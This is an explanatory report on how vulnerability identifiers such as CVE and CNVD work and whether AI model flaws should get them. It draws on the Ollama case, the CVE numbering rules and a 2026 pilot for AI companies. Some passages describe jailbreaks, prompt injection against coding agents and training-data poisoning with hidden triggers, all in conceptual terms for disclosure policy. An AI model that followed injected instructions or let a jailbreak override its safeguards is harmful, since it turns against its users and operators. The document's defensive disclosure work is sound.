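# Common Vulnerability Reporting and Naming Standards for AI Systems Across Countries

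## Vulnerabilities, identifiers and disclosure: the basic ideas

A vulnerability identifier is a public number for one security flaw in one product. Companies, governments and researchers use it to check that they mean the same flaw, whatever language they work in. The best-known identifiers for ordinary software come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort. Conventional software in an artificial intelligence (AI) product can also get a CVE ID, but there is no settled practice for numbering problems in an AI model's behaviour. Developers, databases and governments each collect reports of these problems in their own way.

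A case from 2025 shows the trouble caused when a vulnerability has no common number. Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own computers. On 1 March 2025 CNVD (2025), a Chinese national vulnerability database, published entry CNVD-2025-04094, whose title translates as "Ollama unauthorised access vulnerability". CNVD explained that Ollama has no login or access control by default, so outsiders who can reach it over a network can use it. CNVD rated the flaw "high" but listed no version numbers and gave no detailed fix. The security company NSFOCUS's *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* was more specific. It warned that all versions were affected and that no repaired version existed, and advised users to keep the program off the public internet or put a login in front of it.

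MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, published *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) on the CVE list on 18 December 2025. The entry describes a "critical authentication bypass" in Ollama versions up to and including 0.12.3. This is very probably the flaw that CNVD had published nine months earlier, since both texts describe Ollama answering network requests without checking who sent them. But neither entry cites the other, and their wording differs. "Bypass" suggests that somebody got round an authentication check, while the Chinese text describes a system with no such check.

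Suppose a hospital in Chengdu has applied the workaround NSFOCUS recommends, and a partner hospital in Zagreb has upgraded to version 0.13 because MITRE's description covers versions only up to 0.12.3. Neither hospital can tell from the two entries whether the upgrade makes the workaround unnecessary.

CVE IDs let their users tell whether two entries concern the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) in Spain, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) in Croatia and NVD's *CVE-2025-63389 Detail* (2025) in the United States all have the same number, so staff in those countries can match the entries without comparing the text.

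### Weakness, vulnerability, flaw, hazard, incident

A weakness is a general type of mistake. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition in software, hardware or a service that could contribute to vulnerabilities. For example, leaving an important function without a login is a weakness found in many products.

A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in one product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an attacker must also be able to exploit it to harm confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and settings stay as their owners left them) or availability (the service keeps running). Ollama's missing login qualifies on all three counts because CNVD listed stolen models, altered settings and denial of service among the possible results.

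"Flaw" is the widest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses the term for any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker. For example, a model running in Ollama has a flaw if it regularly gives wrong drug doses to nurses who ask ordinary questions.

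A single wrong answer from an AI system is usually not enough for a useful vulnerability report. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) give the example of a spam filter, which users expect to misfile some mail. Reporting one missed message is therefore of little use, but reporting an easy, repeatable way to bypass the filter is helpful. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, and that distinguishing these from expected errors takes case-by-case judgement.

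A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident, and an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. An Ollama server that a clinic has left open to the internet is a hazard. If an outsider changes the server's settings and a patient comes to harm, that is an incident.

These definitions vary a little between bodies. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If an outsider uses the clinic's server for an hour and damages nothing, the violation of the clinic's policy is enough to make the event an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition, but under the OECD's it looks more like a hazard. Longpre and colleagues also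 define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, with safety engineers commonly using the first term and security specialists the second. A hazard report and a vulnerability report may therefore concern the same thing.

People who agree on terms can still disagree on the facts. NSFOCUS reported that the Ollama flaw was "found to be in use", apparently by attackers. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" for exploitation in a note attached to MITRE's record in December 2025.

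### Models, weights and the software around them

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so there is seldom a faulty line of code to correct. Cattell and Ghosh list the remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. They add that such problems are often probabilistic, with no clear boundary between an exploited model and an unexploited one.

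The application around the model is conventional software. It passes the user's request to the model, shows the answer, and may connect the model to files, email or other programs. Ollama is part of this outer layer, and its missing login is a flaw in that layer. An unprotected copy exposes any model it runs, so switching to a better model doesn't fix the problem.

People mainly use a model either by downloading it or by sending requests over the internet to a hosted one. The developer of a downloadable model publishes the weights for anyone to copy, which is how Ollama's users get their models. The developer cannot recall those copies, and each operator has to install any improved version. A hosted model stays on computers run by its developer or another provider. The provider can repair it for everybody at once, but as Cattell and Ghosh note, customers often cannot see which version they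 are using, and outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem after a repair.

A hosted model's name can also cover many configurations. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several model families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location to fix a flaw. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

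Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two kinds of AI flaw that come up frequently. A jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, is an input or method that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The person using the model is typically the one who jailbreaks it, but is often the victim of prompt injection. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that the security company Aikido traced prompt injection to models' difficulty in telling content from instructions.

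The catalogue of weakness types has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a copy of that entry in a European vulnerability database, includes advice to retest whenever an operator adopts a new model or the weights change. The model behind an application can start to behave differently while the application's version number stays the same, so the version number may not be enough to tell whether a flaw is present.

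Suppliers have not handled such flaws consistently. The researcher Aonan Guan reported prompt injection flaws in AI coding agents (programs that act on a developer's behalf) from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three paid Guan a reward, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, but none assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory. People still using an older version therefore had nothing to look up. In August 2026, however, other researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic did assign an identifier, CVE-2026-54316. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the researchers located the problem in the software that manages the agents' tools and permissions, rather than in the model's behaviour alone.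 A flaw in that software looks much more like those that CVE IDs already cover.

### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Claude Code Security Review, one of the products Guan tested, is itself a tool for finding vulnerabilities. If it detects a missing check in a company's payroll program, the flaw is in the payroll program, and the usual procedures for naming and reporting software vulnerabilities apply, as if a person had found it. Guan showed that hidden instructions could mislead the tool, which is a flaw in an AI system. Questions about naming AI flaws concern cases like Guan's. Vulnerabilities found by AI still matter to those questions because they pass through the same numbering bodies and databases, and a large volume of them takes up staff time that AI flaws would also need.

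### How coordinated disclosure works

If someone who discovers a flaw published it at once, attackers would learn of it before users could protect themselves. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes who takes part. A finder identifies the vulnerability, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the supplier that makes or maintains the product. The supplier checks the report and prepares a repair while everyone involved observes an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until an agreed date. On that date the supplier or the finder publishes an advisory, ideally with an identifier, and the deployers, the organisations that run the product, install the repair.

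A coordinator can help when a supplier does not reply or when several suppliers share a flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The CVE Program lists embargoes and agreed publication dates as common elements of disclosure policies but imposes no policy of its own. It lets its members reserve a CVE number before publication. For example, MITRE reserved CVE-2025-63389 on 27 October 2025, seven weeks before the record appeared.

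The procedure works best when one supplier can make the repair, which is often not the case for AI flaws. Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar systems, but that researchers often report it to only one developer. The other developers then have no chance to prepare, and publishing the flaw on a date that suits the first developer may put the others' users at risk.

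A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) helps organisations deal with attacks and vulnerabilities. Many countries have a national CSIRT that also coordinates disclosure, and some national CSIRTs assign CVE IDs themselves.

AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They study what the models can do and how well the models' safeguards work, whereas a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) deals mostly with software and networks.

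### Four separate jobs

People often say "the CVE" to mean a flaw's number, its type, its severity score and the warning about it all at once. These come from four different jobs: identifying, classifying, rating and distributing. CVE began in 1999, and Cattell and Ghosh date the formal start of the classification and scoring systems to the mid-2000s. A comparison with GitLab's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025), an entry in the software company's advisory database, shows that different organisations did different jobs for the Ollama flaw and reached different results.

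| | CNVD | MITRE, with CISA's additions | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CNVD-2025-04094 | CVE-2025-63389 | CVE-2025-63389 |
| Affected versions | None listed | Up to 0.12.3 | Up to 0.13.5 |
| Weakness type | None listed | Missing authentication for critical function (CWE-306) | Improper access control (CWE-284) |
| Severity | High | 9.8 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 |

**Identifying** means giving each flaw one number and linking it to the right product. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, describes CVE's main purpose as identifying vulnerabilities uniquely and associating them with specific versions of software. MITRE supplied the number, but the record's supplier, product and version fields all contain "n/a", and the version limit appears only in the description. A program that uses those fields to compare installed software with the CVE list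 would find no match. The hospital in Zagreb runs version 0.13, which is safe according to MITRE's description but vulnerable according to GitLab's.

**Classifying** means assigning the flaw to a weakness type in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a CVE ID identifies a specific vulnerability in a specific product. MITRE left the type blank, and the next day CISA filled it in as missing authentication, which is close to CNVD's description of a program with no login. GitLab's category is broader but compatible.

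**Rating** means estimating severity, usually on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CISA and GitLab used the same version of CVSS and disagreed on only one input. CISA judged that an attack could seriously damage availability, and GitLab judged that it would not affect availability at all. OSV's *GHSA-f6mr-38g8-39rg* (2025), which uses GitHub's own identifier for the flaw, has a third score, 9.3. This score overstates the disagreement because it also assumes no loss of availability but uses a newer version of CVSS.

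**Distributing** means getting the information to the people who must act on it. In March 2026 Snyk's commercial database published *GHSA-f6mr-38g8-39rg Affecting ollama package* (2026), which advised users of Wolfi, a Linux distribution, to upgrade their Ollama package to version 0.14.0. GitLab still listed no solution in May. Snyk had filed its advice under GitHub's identifier and marked the CVE ID "not available", so a search by CVE ID could easily miss it.

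Distribution can begin before the other jobs are done. On 6 April 2026, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, issued a warning about several vulnerabilities in the AI agent OpenClaw. It added CVE IDs two weeks later, according to the revision history in the copy of the warning kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

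## How the CVE system names a software vulnerability

Staff at MITRE ran into the naming problem while protecting their network in the late 1990s. They used scanners and intrusion detectors from several vendors, and each vendor had its own database and names for vulnerabilities. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, that let outsiders reach files by guessing an identifier. It was listed as "nfs-guess" in one database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in one scanner. CERT/CC's advisory covered it along with other flaws, under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Somebody had to read the descriptions to match the three entries.

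Vulnerabilities were also hard to count. One scanner ran 13 checks for Network File System (NFS) problems, while a search for NFS gave 20 results in one database and 4 in another. Mann and Christey could not tell how many NFS vulnerabilities there were.

Mann and Christey proposed a single public list to which every database would link. Matching n databases directly takes n(n−1)/2 mappings, because each pair needs its own, but matching them all to one list takes only n. Ten databases would need 10 mappings instead of 45. A common list can lose some precision, such as when one database has a single broad entry where another has several narrow ones. They accepted this because the alternative was to maintain all the direct mappings, which nobody was doing.

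Each entry needed only a unique name and a description that distinguished it from the others. Mann and Christey had tried to record exactly which operating systems each vulnerability affected, but gave up because the information was incomplete and the testing would have been overwhelming. They expected every extra field to cause more disagreement. They pointed out that Lavoisier and other chemists listed 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published the periodic table. Security specialists could likewise agree on names before settling how to classify vulnerabilities.

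The CVE list started in 1999 with 321 entries, according to Rijo's *CVE* (2026). Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that vendors' databases had used ten different names for one flaw on the list, CVE-1999-0067. In an October 1999 mailing-list message quoted in Aylward's *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (1999), Ted Doty called the list a good start but complained that it lacked operating-system information and a structure for browsing. Adoption still spread, and an email to the CVE editorial board, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006), reported that the program for evaluating products' compatibility with CVE had continued to grow.

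### One vulnerability, hour by hour

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that assign IDs to flaws in their own products. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules, in force since 25 August 2026, sets out the current procedure. In these rules, "must" indicates a requirement and "should" indicates a recommendation.

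Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital appointment program shows patients' letters to anyone who changes a number in the web address. A patient has already posted about the flaw online, so it is public. The researcher asks for a CVE ID.

**Determination.** A CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists. This case is easy because strangers can read confidential letters. Default settings are harder to judge, and version 4.2.0 of the rules has new guidance on them. A CNA should count a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but may decline to if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. Ollama's missing login could arguably fall under either provision. If a supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but the rules contain no advice to agree with a supplier's denial.

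**First refusal.** The CNA with the most appropriate scope, here the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) list time limits on this right among the three biggest changes in that year's rules. If the supplier declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That CNA is often a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, which assigned the Ollama flaw its ID. CNAs of last resort handle cases outside other CNAs' scopes.

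The table shows the slowest timeline the rules allow, assuming the supplier never replies, the Root learns of this immediately, and the new CNA announces the ID as soon as it assigns it.

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher asks the supplier for a CVE ID |
| 72 | The supplier's time runs out and the Root takes over |
| 144 | Deadline for the CNA chosen by the Root to assign an ID |
| 168 | The CNA should have published the CVE Record |
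| 216 | The CNA must have published the CVE Record |

These waits add up to nine days. The process is shorter if the supplier refuses after, say, five hours, and there is no first wait if the supplier has already announced that it will not assign CVE IDs. But the Root's 72 hours start only when it learns of the refusal, so a case that nobody passes on to the Root can wait much longer.

These two 72-hour limits apply only to public flaws. If the appointment flaw were still secret and the supplier denied that it was a vulnerability, the researcher would have to open a dispute. If the supplier accepted the flaw but did not want to assign it an ID, the researcher could ask a CNA of last resort to do so. The researcher could also assign the ID if their own organisation were a CNA with a suitable scope.

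A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will be public, and the product is within its scope. It does not have to wait for a fix. It must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. If it cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an ID so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

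OpenAI's policy for its own products is to share the reserved ID during an embargo with the person who reported the flaw, and to publish the ID later with an advisory. If nobody ever publishes the flaw, the CNA must reject the ID.

A CVE Record must identify at least one product that is or might be affected, state the vulnerability's type or cause, include an English description, and link to at least one public source other than itself. Since August 2026, a CNA that cannot yet determine the type may say so and add it later. The description can supply required information that the structured fields lack, as it does in MITRE's Ollama record.

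Anyone may challenge a decision about whether something is a vulnerability, the assignment of a CVE ID, or the content of a CVE record. If the parties cannot settle the matter, they follow a separate dispute policy. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can mark a record "disputed", with an explanation, or reject the record.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, described such a disagreement in *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, June 2026). The curl project is its own CNA and has published 57 vulnerabilities with CVE IDs. He explained that the team rates real security problems from low to critical but gives no ID to a few issues whose risk it considers minuscule. A reporter can consider the same issue a vulnerability, and the CVE definition doesn't settle the disagreement because it sets no minimum severity.

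### One number or several

Vulnerability reports often describe several problems. The main test for whether each gets its own ID is whether the supplier could fix it independently. If the appointment program also stores passwords unprotected, the supplier could fix either flaw without fixing the other, so each gets its own ID. But if one error can occur only when another occurs first, the two count as one vulnerability.

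When several products have the same flaw, the number of IDs depends on whether they share the vulnerable code. The appointment program and a pharmacy's ordering system must share one ID if both contain the same faulty library, but each should get its own if their programmers made the same mistake independently.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign one ID when it is unsure whether two problems can be fixed independently, but several when it is unsure whether two products share code.

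The rules treat technical specifications separately. If a specification can be used securely, each program that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. If it can't, a single ID covers all the programs that use it.

If a CNA has miscounted vulnerabilities, it can later split one CVE ID into several or merge several into one. After a merge, it must reject the redundant records.

Deciding what counts as one vulnerability takes a lot of work. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026), a series about running vulnerability databases, notes that even a yearly total depends on a clear policy for these decisions. When thousands of disclosures arrive in a day, a small ambiguity can add many hours to analysts' work.

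In the summer of 2026, one CNA began putting several vulnerabilities into a single record, citing rising volumes and efficiency. At the program's governing Board meeting on 5 August, participants objected that this disrupts security tools that need to identify each vulnerability separately, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). For example, if a record covers five flaws and attackers are using one of them, a hospital that receives a warning and looks up its CVE ID cannot tell which flaw the warning concerns.

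Version 4.2.0 only recommends separate IDs for separate vulnerabilities. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record a plan to change "should" to "must" in the relevant provisions. The Board also wanted a formal sequence of penalties for CNAs that do not comply, from a notice and retraining up to removal.

### Who supervises whom

The Board heads the CVE Program and approves its rules. The members listed in its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August include people from the US government, MITRE, Microsoft, Red Hat and Panasonic, and some with no listed employer. MITRE is the Secretariat and handles the administration.

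Top-Level Roots rank below the Board, followed by Roots and then CNAs. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, written around the time of the 2024 changes, lists CISA and MITRE as the Top-Level Roots and gives a total of more than 380 partners. The CVE Program had more than 500 CNAs by May 2026, according to its *CVE Announce* (2026).

If two CNAs claim the same vulnerability and cannot agree, the lowest-level body that supervises both makes the decision. Two European CNAs under the same Root can therefore settle the matter in Europe. If the CNAs have different Roots, the case goes to a Top-Level Root or to a council of Roots.

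This structure let CVE become international without a treaty, because an organisation joins by accepting the rules and agreeing a scope. A Root can guide its CNAs on what counts as a vulnerability, so that the program can adapt to "different industries, technologies, legal regimes, and cultures". A Root can also add its own rules if a Top-Level Root approves them and they do not conflict with the common ones. The Board can revoke a CNA's status for serious or repeated violations, but it has no power over governments.

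A regional body can take over the supervision of CNAs. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a Root for European organisations, trained four new CNAs and took over seven from MITRE. DIVD, a Dutch CNA, wrote in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* that disclosure is too important to depend on one organisation in one country, and pointed to US budget cuts and shifting priorities. The move did not require DIVD to leave CVE or use a different kind of number. CERT@VDE in Germany also became a Root, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025).

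CISA, a US agency, is the CVE program's sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A funding crisis in 2025 exposed the risk of relying on one sponsor. Participation is voluntary, so a country can run its own numbering system, as China does with CNVD.

### What CVE leaves to others

The CVE rules recommend using CWE to state the type of weakness, and they do not require a severity score. CNAs may include a CVSS score, and national databases can later add scores, weakness types and product details, a process called enrichment.

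This division lets people disagree about a flaw's severity while using the same CVE ID to refer to it. A hospital that exposes the appointment program to the internet may need to repair it today, while one that runs it on an isolated network can wait.

But it also means that somebody else has to add the details missing from a bare record. In May 2026 the CVE Program recognized 261 CNAs, about half of the total, for enriching their own records. That was only slightly more than the 242 it recognized in August 2025, although the program had added many CNAs in between.

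### The surge of 2026

Rijo reports that the CVE list had more than 300,000 entries by October 2026. ThreatCluster's *AI Companies Urged to Enhance Role in CVE Program Amid Rising Vulnerabilities* gives 18,274 new CVEs for 2026 up to about mid-April, 27.9% more than a year earlier. At that pace, the year's total would be roughly 64,000.

The numbers in the IDs are a poor guide to this total because CNAs can reserve blocks of numbers in advance, and some of those numbers stay unused. Rijo's example of an ID, CVE-2026-109618, doesn't mean that CNAs published 109,618 vulnerabilities in 2026.

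AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, the people who look after such projects (Anthropic, 2026). It had 37,966 candidate findings in total. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as valid.

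Only 629 findings had led to a repair by the project, and only 733 advisories had a CVE ID or GitHub's equivalent. Embargoes probably explain part of the gap, since many flaws were not yet public. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. Even so, about 4,500 reported findings had no repair, and many could need CVE IDs later.

The CVE Program held an online forum about using AI to find vulnerabilities on 30 July 2026. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the program's notes (CVE Program, 2026), some participants had seen report volumes rise tenfold or more, with many duplicates and false positives. Several said that obviously poor AI-written reports were disappearing and that even wrong reports now looked professional, so staff could no longer dismiss them at a glance. Participants used AI to draft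 CVE Records and reproduce flaws, but most still had more work than before.

Daniel Larson of CISA explained that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in components with no obvious owner, so more cases fall to CNAs of last resort. These CNAs need the supplier's expertise to judge a flaw, but overloaded suppliers may not answer in time. The case can then move to another CNA under the 72-hour limits, but this does not ensure that anyone handling it understands the product.

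Other speakers were less worried. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that a longer list partly reflects more organisations documenting what they find. His colleague Ben Edwards saw signs of recent growth in CNAs' publications but warned against relying on anecdotes, because a human must still review every finding before it becomes a CVE Record. Gamblin's point concerns risk to users, and it is consistent with the complaints about workload because harmless or false reports also take time to check. The survey respondents chose to attend, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run, so the tenfold increases may not be typical.

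### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE Program (Infosecurity Magazine). *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July.

The CVE Program also designed a six-month pilot for leading AI companies that want to assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* adds conditions to the normal rules. A person must validate each finding, and the company must provide reproducible evidence, state the weakness type and check for duplicates. Where feasible, the company should also propose a fix, unless the maintainer has said not to.

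The pilot protects suppliers' control over their own products. If the supplier of the appointment program is a CNA, the AI company must not assign an ID. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it can go to any CNA. The company may assign an ID itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

In August the Board was still explaining the pilot to the CVE community. It confirmed that the pilot does not change the existing rules or anyone's scope. It also asked a small group to look into duplicates, scope and who gets credit for AI-assisted discoveries, and to propose adjustments or confirm that none were needed. The pilot concludes with a formal review, after which the program may continue, change, expand or discontinue it.

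The conditions should improve reports from the companies that take part. They will do little about the weak reports that forum participants complained about, because many of those come from individuals using AI tools, who have no CNA status to lose.

### Why CVE worked, and its defects

CVE was easy to adopt because it only named vulnerabilities. A vendor could keep its own database, categories and severity ratings and add a column for the CVE ID. Mann and Christey chose to leave out other fields, but today's records also require a product and a weakness type. Competing vendors still don't have to agree on how serious a flaw is to use the same name for it.

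Delegating ID assignment let the list grow far beyond what one office could handle. Stenberg writes that the curl team now gets a new ID with a single automated request and no longer has to involve outsiders. Delegation also gives the work to suppliers, who know their own products best.

Delegation creates a conflict of interest, because a supplier may prefer not to publicise its own flaws. This concern came up in October 2026 when Flock, which makes surveillance cameras and licence plate readers, became a CNA for its own products. Kapko (2026), in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, asked whether the public should trust the company with that authority. The time limits offer some protection once a flaw is public. Version 4.2.0 adds another safeguard, under which a CNA effectively loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only from people who agree to restrictive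 terms, such as a ban on publishing. A supplier that disputes a flaw that is not yet public is harder to overrule, because no deadline requires the case to go to a Root.

The third strength is free access. Anyone can copy the CVE list, and each record must link to at least one public source. Suppliers that are CNAs must also publish their vulnerability information without requiring a login. Mann and Christey found that some of the best databases of the 1990s were copyrighted, so nobody could have built a common list on them.

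However, CVE does not list every vulnerability, so an organisation that checks its software only against CVE will miss some. In August 2026, CISA told US federal agencies that the list is not comprehensive and that they should also repair flaws without a CVE ID, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Evidence on duplicates and delays is mainly anecdotal. Forum participants reported both, along with publishing backlogs, but gave no system-wide rates. The Ollama flaw got a CVE ID more than seven months after CNVD published what is very probably the same flaw. To prevent duplicates, Version 4.2.0 recommends that CNAs ask requesters whether they have already contacted anyone else, which depends on requesters knowing the answer and giving it honestly.

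Of the CVE program's defects, CISA has chosen to work on record quality. In September 2026 it published a framework with four dimensions of quality. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) links the framework to six lines of work that CISA had already announced. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that sceptical experts objected that the framework did not address software identifiers, the standard product names that a hospital's scanner needs to match a record to an installed program. CISA had also not released its baseline measurements, so outsiders had no starting point for judging whether CVE Records were improving.

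## Deciding which AI problems should get an identifier

In the CVE Program, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) applies the same tests to AI problems as to problems in other software. Under rule 4.2.3, it can't reject a report just because the product is a chatbot.

Some reports clearly pass those tests. If a chatbot's website shows one customer's conversations to another, the service has failed to keep them confidential. Safeguard bypasses, or jailbreaks, are much harder to judge.

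### A safeguard bypass under the CVE rules

Suppose a researcher finds a paragraph of odd text that makes a downloadable model comply with almost any forbidden request. For example, the model explains how to make a poison if the paragraph comes before the question. The researcher asks for a CVE ID.

Under rule 4.1.2, a CNA should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rule's examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a service becoming less available, and "another violation of security policy". If a model gives answers its developer has banned, but no data leaks and the model keeps running, the decision depends on whether the ban is a security policy. The developer may well call it a safety policy or a usage policy. The rules leave this to each CNA's judgement.

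Rule 4.1.6 is a more direct obstacle. Under this rule, a CNA should generally not count a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability. Antivirus software is one example, since somebody will always write a virus that it misses, and a filter that screens requests to a chatbot is similar.

The rule makes exceptions when a technique is fundamentally ineffective and when a supplier's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability. A programming mistake that makes a filter read only the first page of a long request can fall under the second exception. A researcher could argue that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective if one paragraph defeats it for almost every request, but the developer could reply that it still stops everyone who doesn't know the paragraph. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a model that was trained to refuse requests and has no separate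 filter.

Under rule 4.4.3, an undecided CNA should assign an ID, which favours the researcher. But the rule doesn't apply to a CNA that considers rule 4.1.6 conclusive, because that CNA is not undecided. Two CNAs could therefore both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions on the same report.

If the developer denies that its model has a vulnerability, the researcher can open a dispute. If the dispute is valid and is with a CNA that MITRE supervises, the request joins MITRE's ordinary queue, and MITRE can assign the ID itself. MITRE notes that such disputes are common when a supplier has a "bug bar", a minimum level of risk that a flaw must meet to get an ID.

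Disputes over whether an issue is a vulnerability can take a long time. In January 2026, the CVE Program Board discussed a case, not identified in the minutes as involving AI, in which a supplier had not regarded an issue as a vulnerability. According to the minutes, the 72-hour limit for assigning an ID should start only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. For a jailbreak, that determination is the difficult step, and it may have no deadline.

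The same paragraph of text would clearly have a security impact if it made a hospital's appointment assistant read out other patients' letters. The model is also the same, but this application has access to confidential information.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in September 2025, the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA argued that CVE IDs generally belong to applications and frameworks (the software that loads and runs a model). According to NVIDIA, most proposals to give a model's flaw a CVE ID actually describe a mistake in the surrounding software, tampering with weights or training data, or statistical behaviour common to all models, such as memorising some of the training data.

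NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection attack, a website passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a query without cleaning it first. The attacker sends many such queries and works out secret data one bit at a time. The vulnerability is in the website, because the database is working as designed. In NVIDIA's view, a model that receives a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and the application should have controlled access or detected the prompt.

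NVIDIA proposes two questions for anyone considering a CVE ID for a model:

- Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help its users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. The exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger. An ID may be useful here because the poisoned weights are a particular file that people can look for and delete. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer checking where data and files came from to assigning an ID.

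The CVE rules allow a CNA to count a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, but forbid it from counting general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a reputable model could therefore get an ID, but a model that its author built as malware probably could not.

NVIDIA is right to ask whether an entry would be useful. An entry saying only that a model can be jailbroken would be true of every model, and a hospital could not act on it. But some jailbreaks work on one version of a model and fail on the next, so people running the older version would have a reason to look up that jailbreak and upgrade. SQL injection is also a general class of attack, yet individual SQL injection vulnerabilities get their own CVE IDs.

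The argument that a jailbroken model is working as designed is weaker. A faulty payroll program also runs its code exactly as written, but people call the result a bug because the developer intended something else. A jailbreak likewise defeats the intention of a developer who trained the model to refuse certain requests.

The database analogy is also imperfect. Programmers can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from a database query, but models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from content, which is how Aikido explained prompt injection. Under the CVE counting rules, functionality that nobody can use securely gets a single ID, which would suggest assigning the ID to the model. NVIDIA could answer that the model can be used securely, because an application can limit which files and tools the model can reach.

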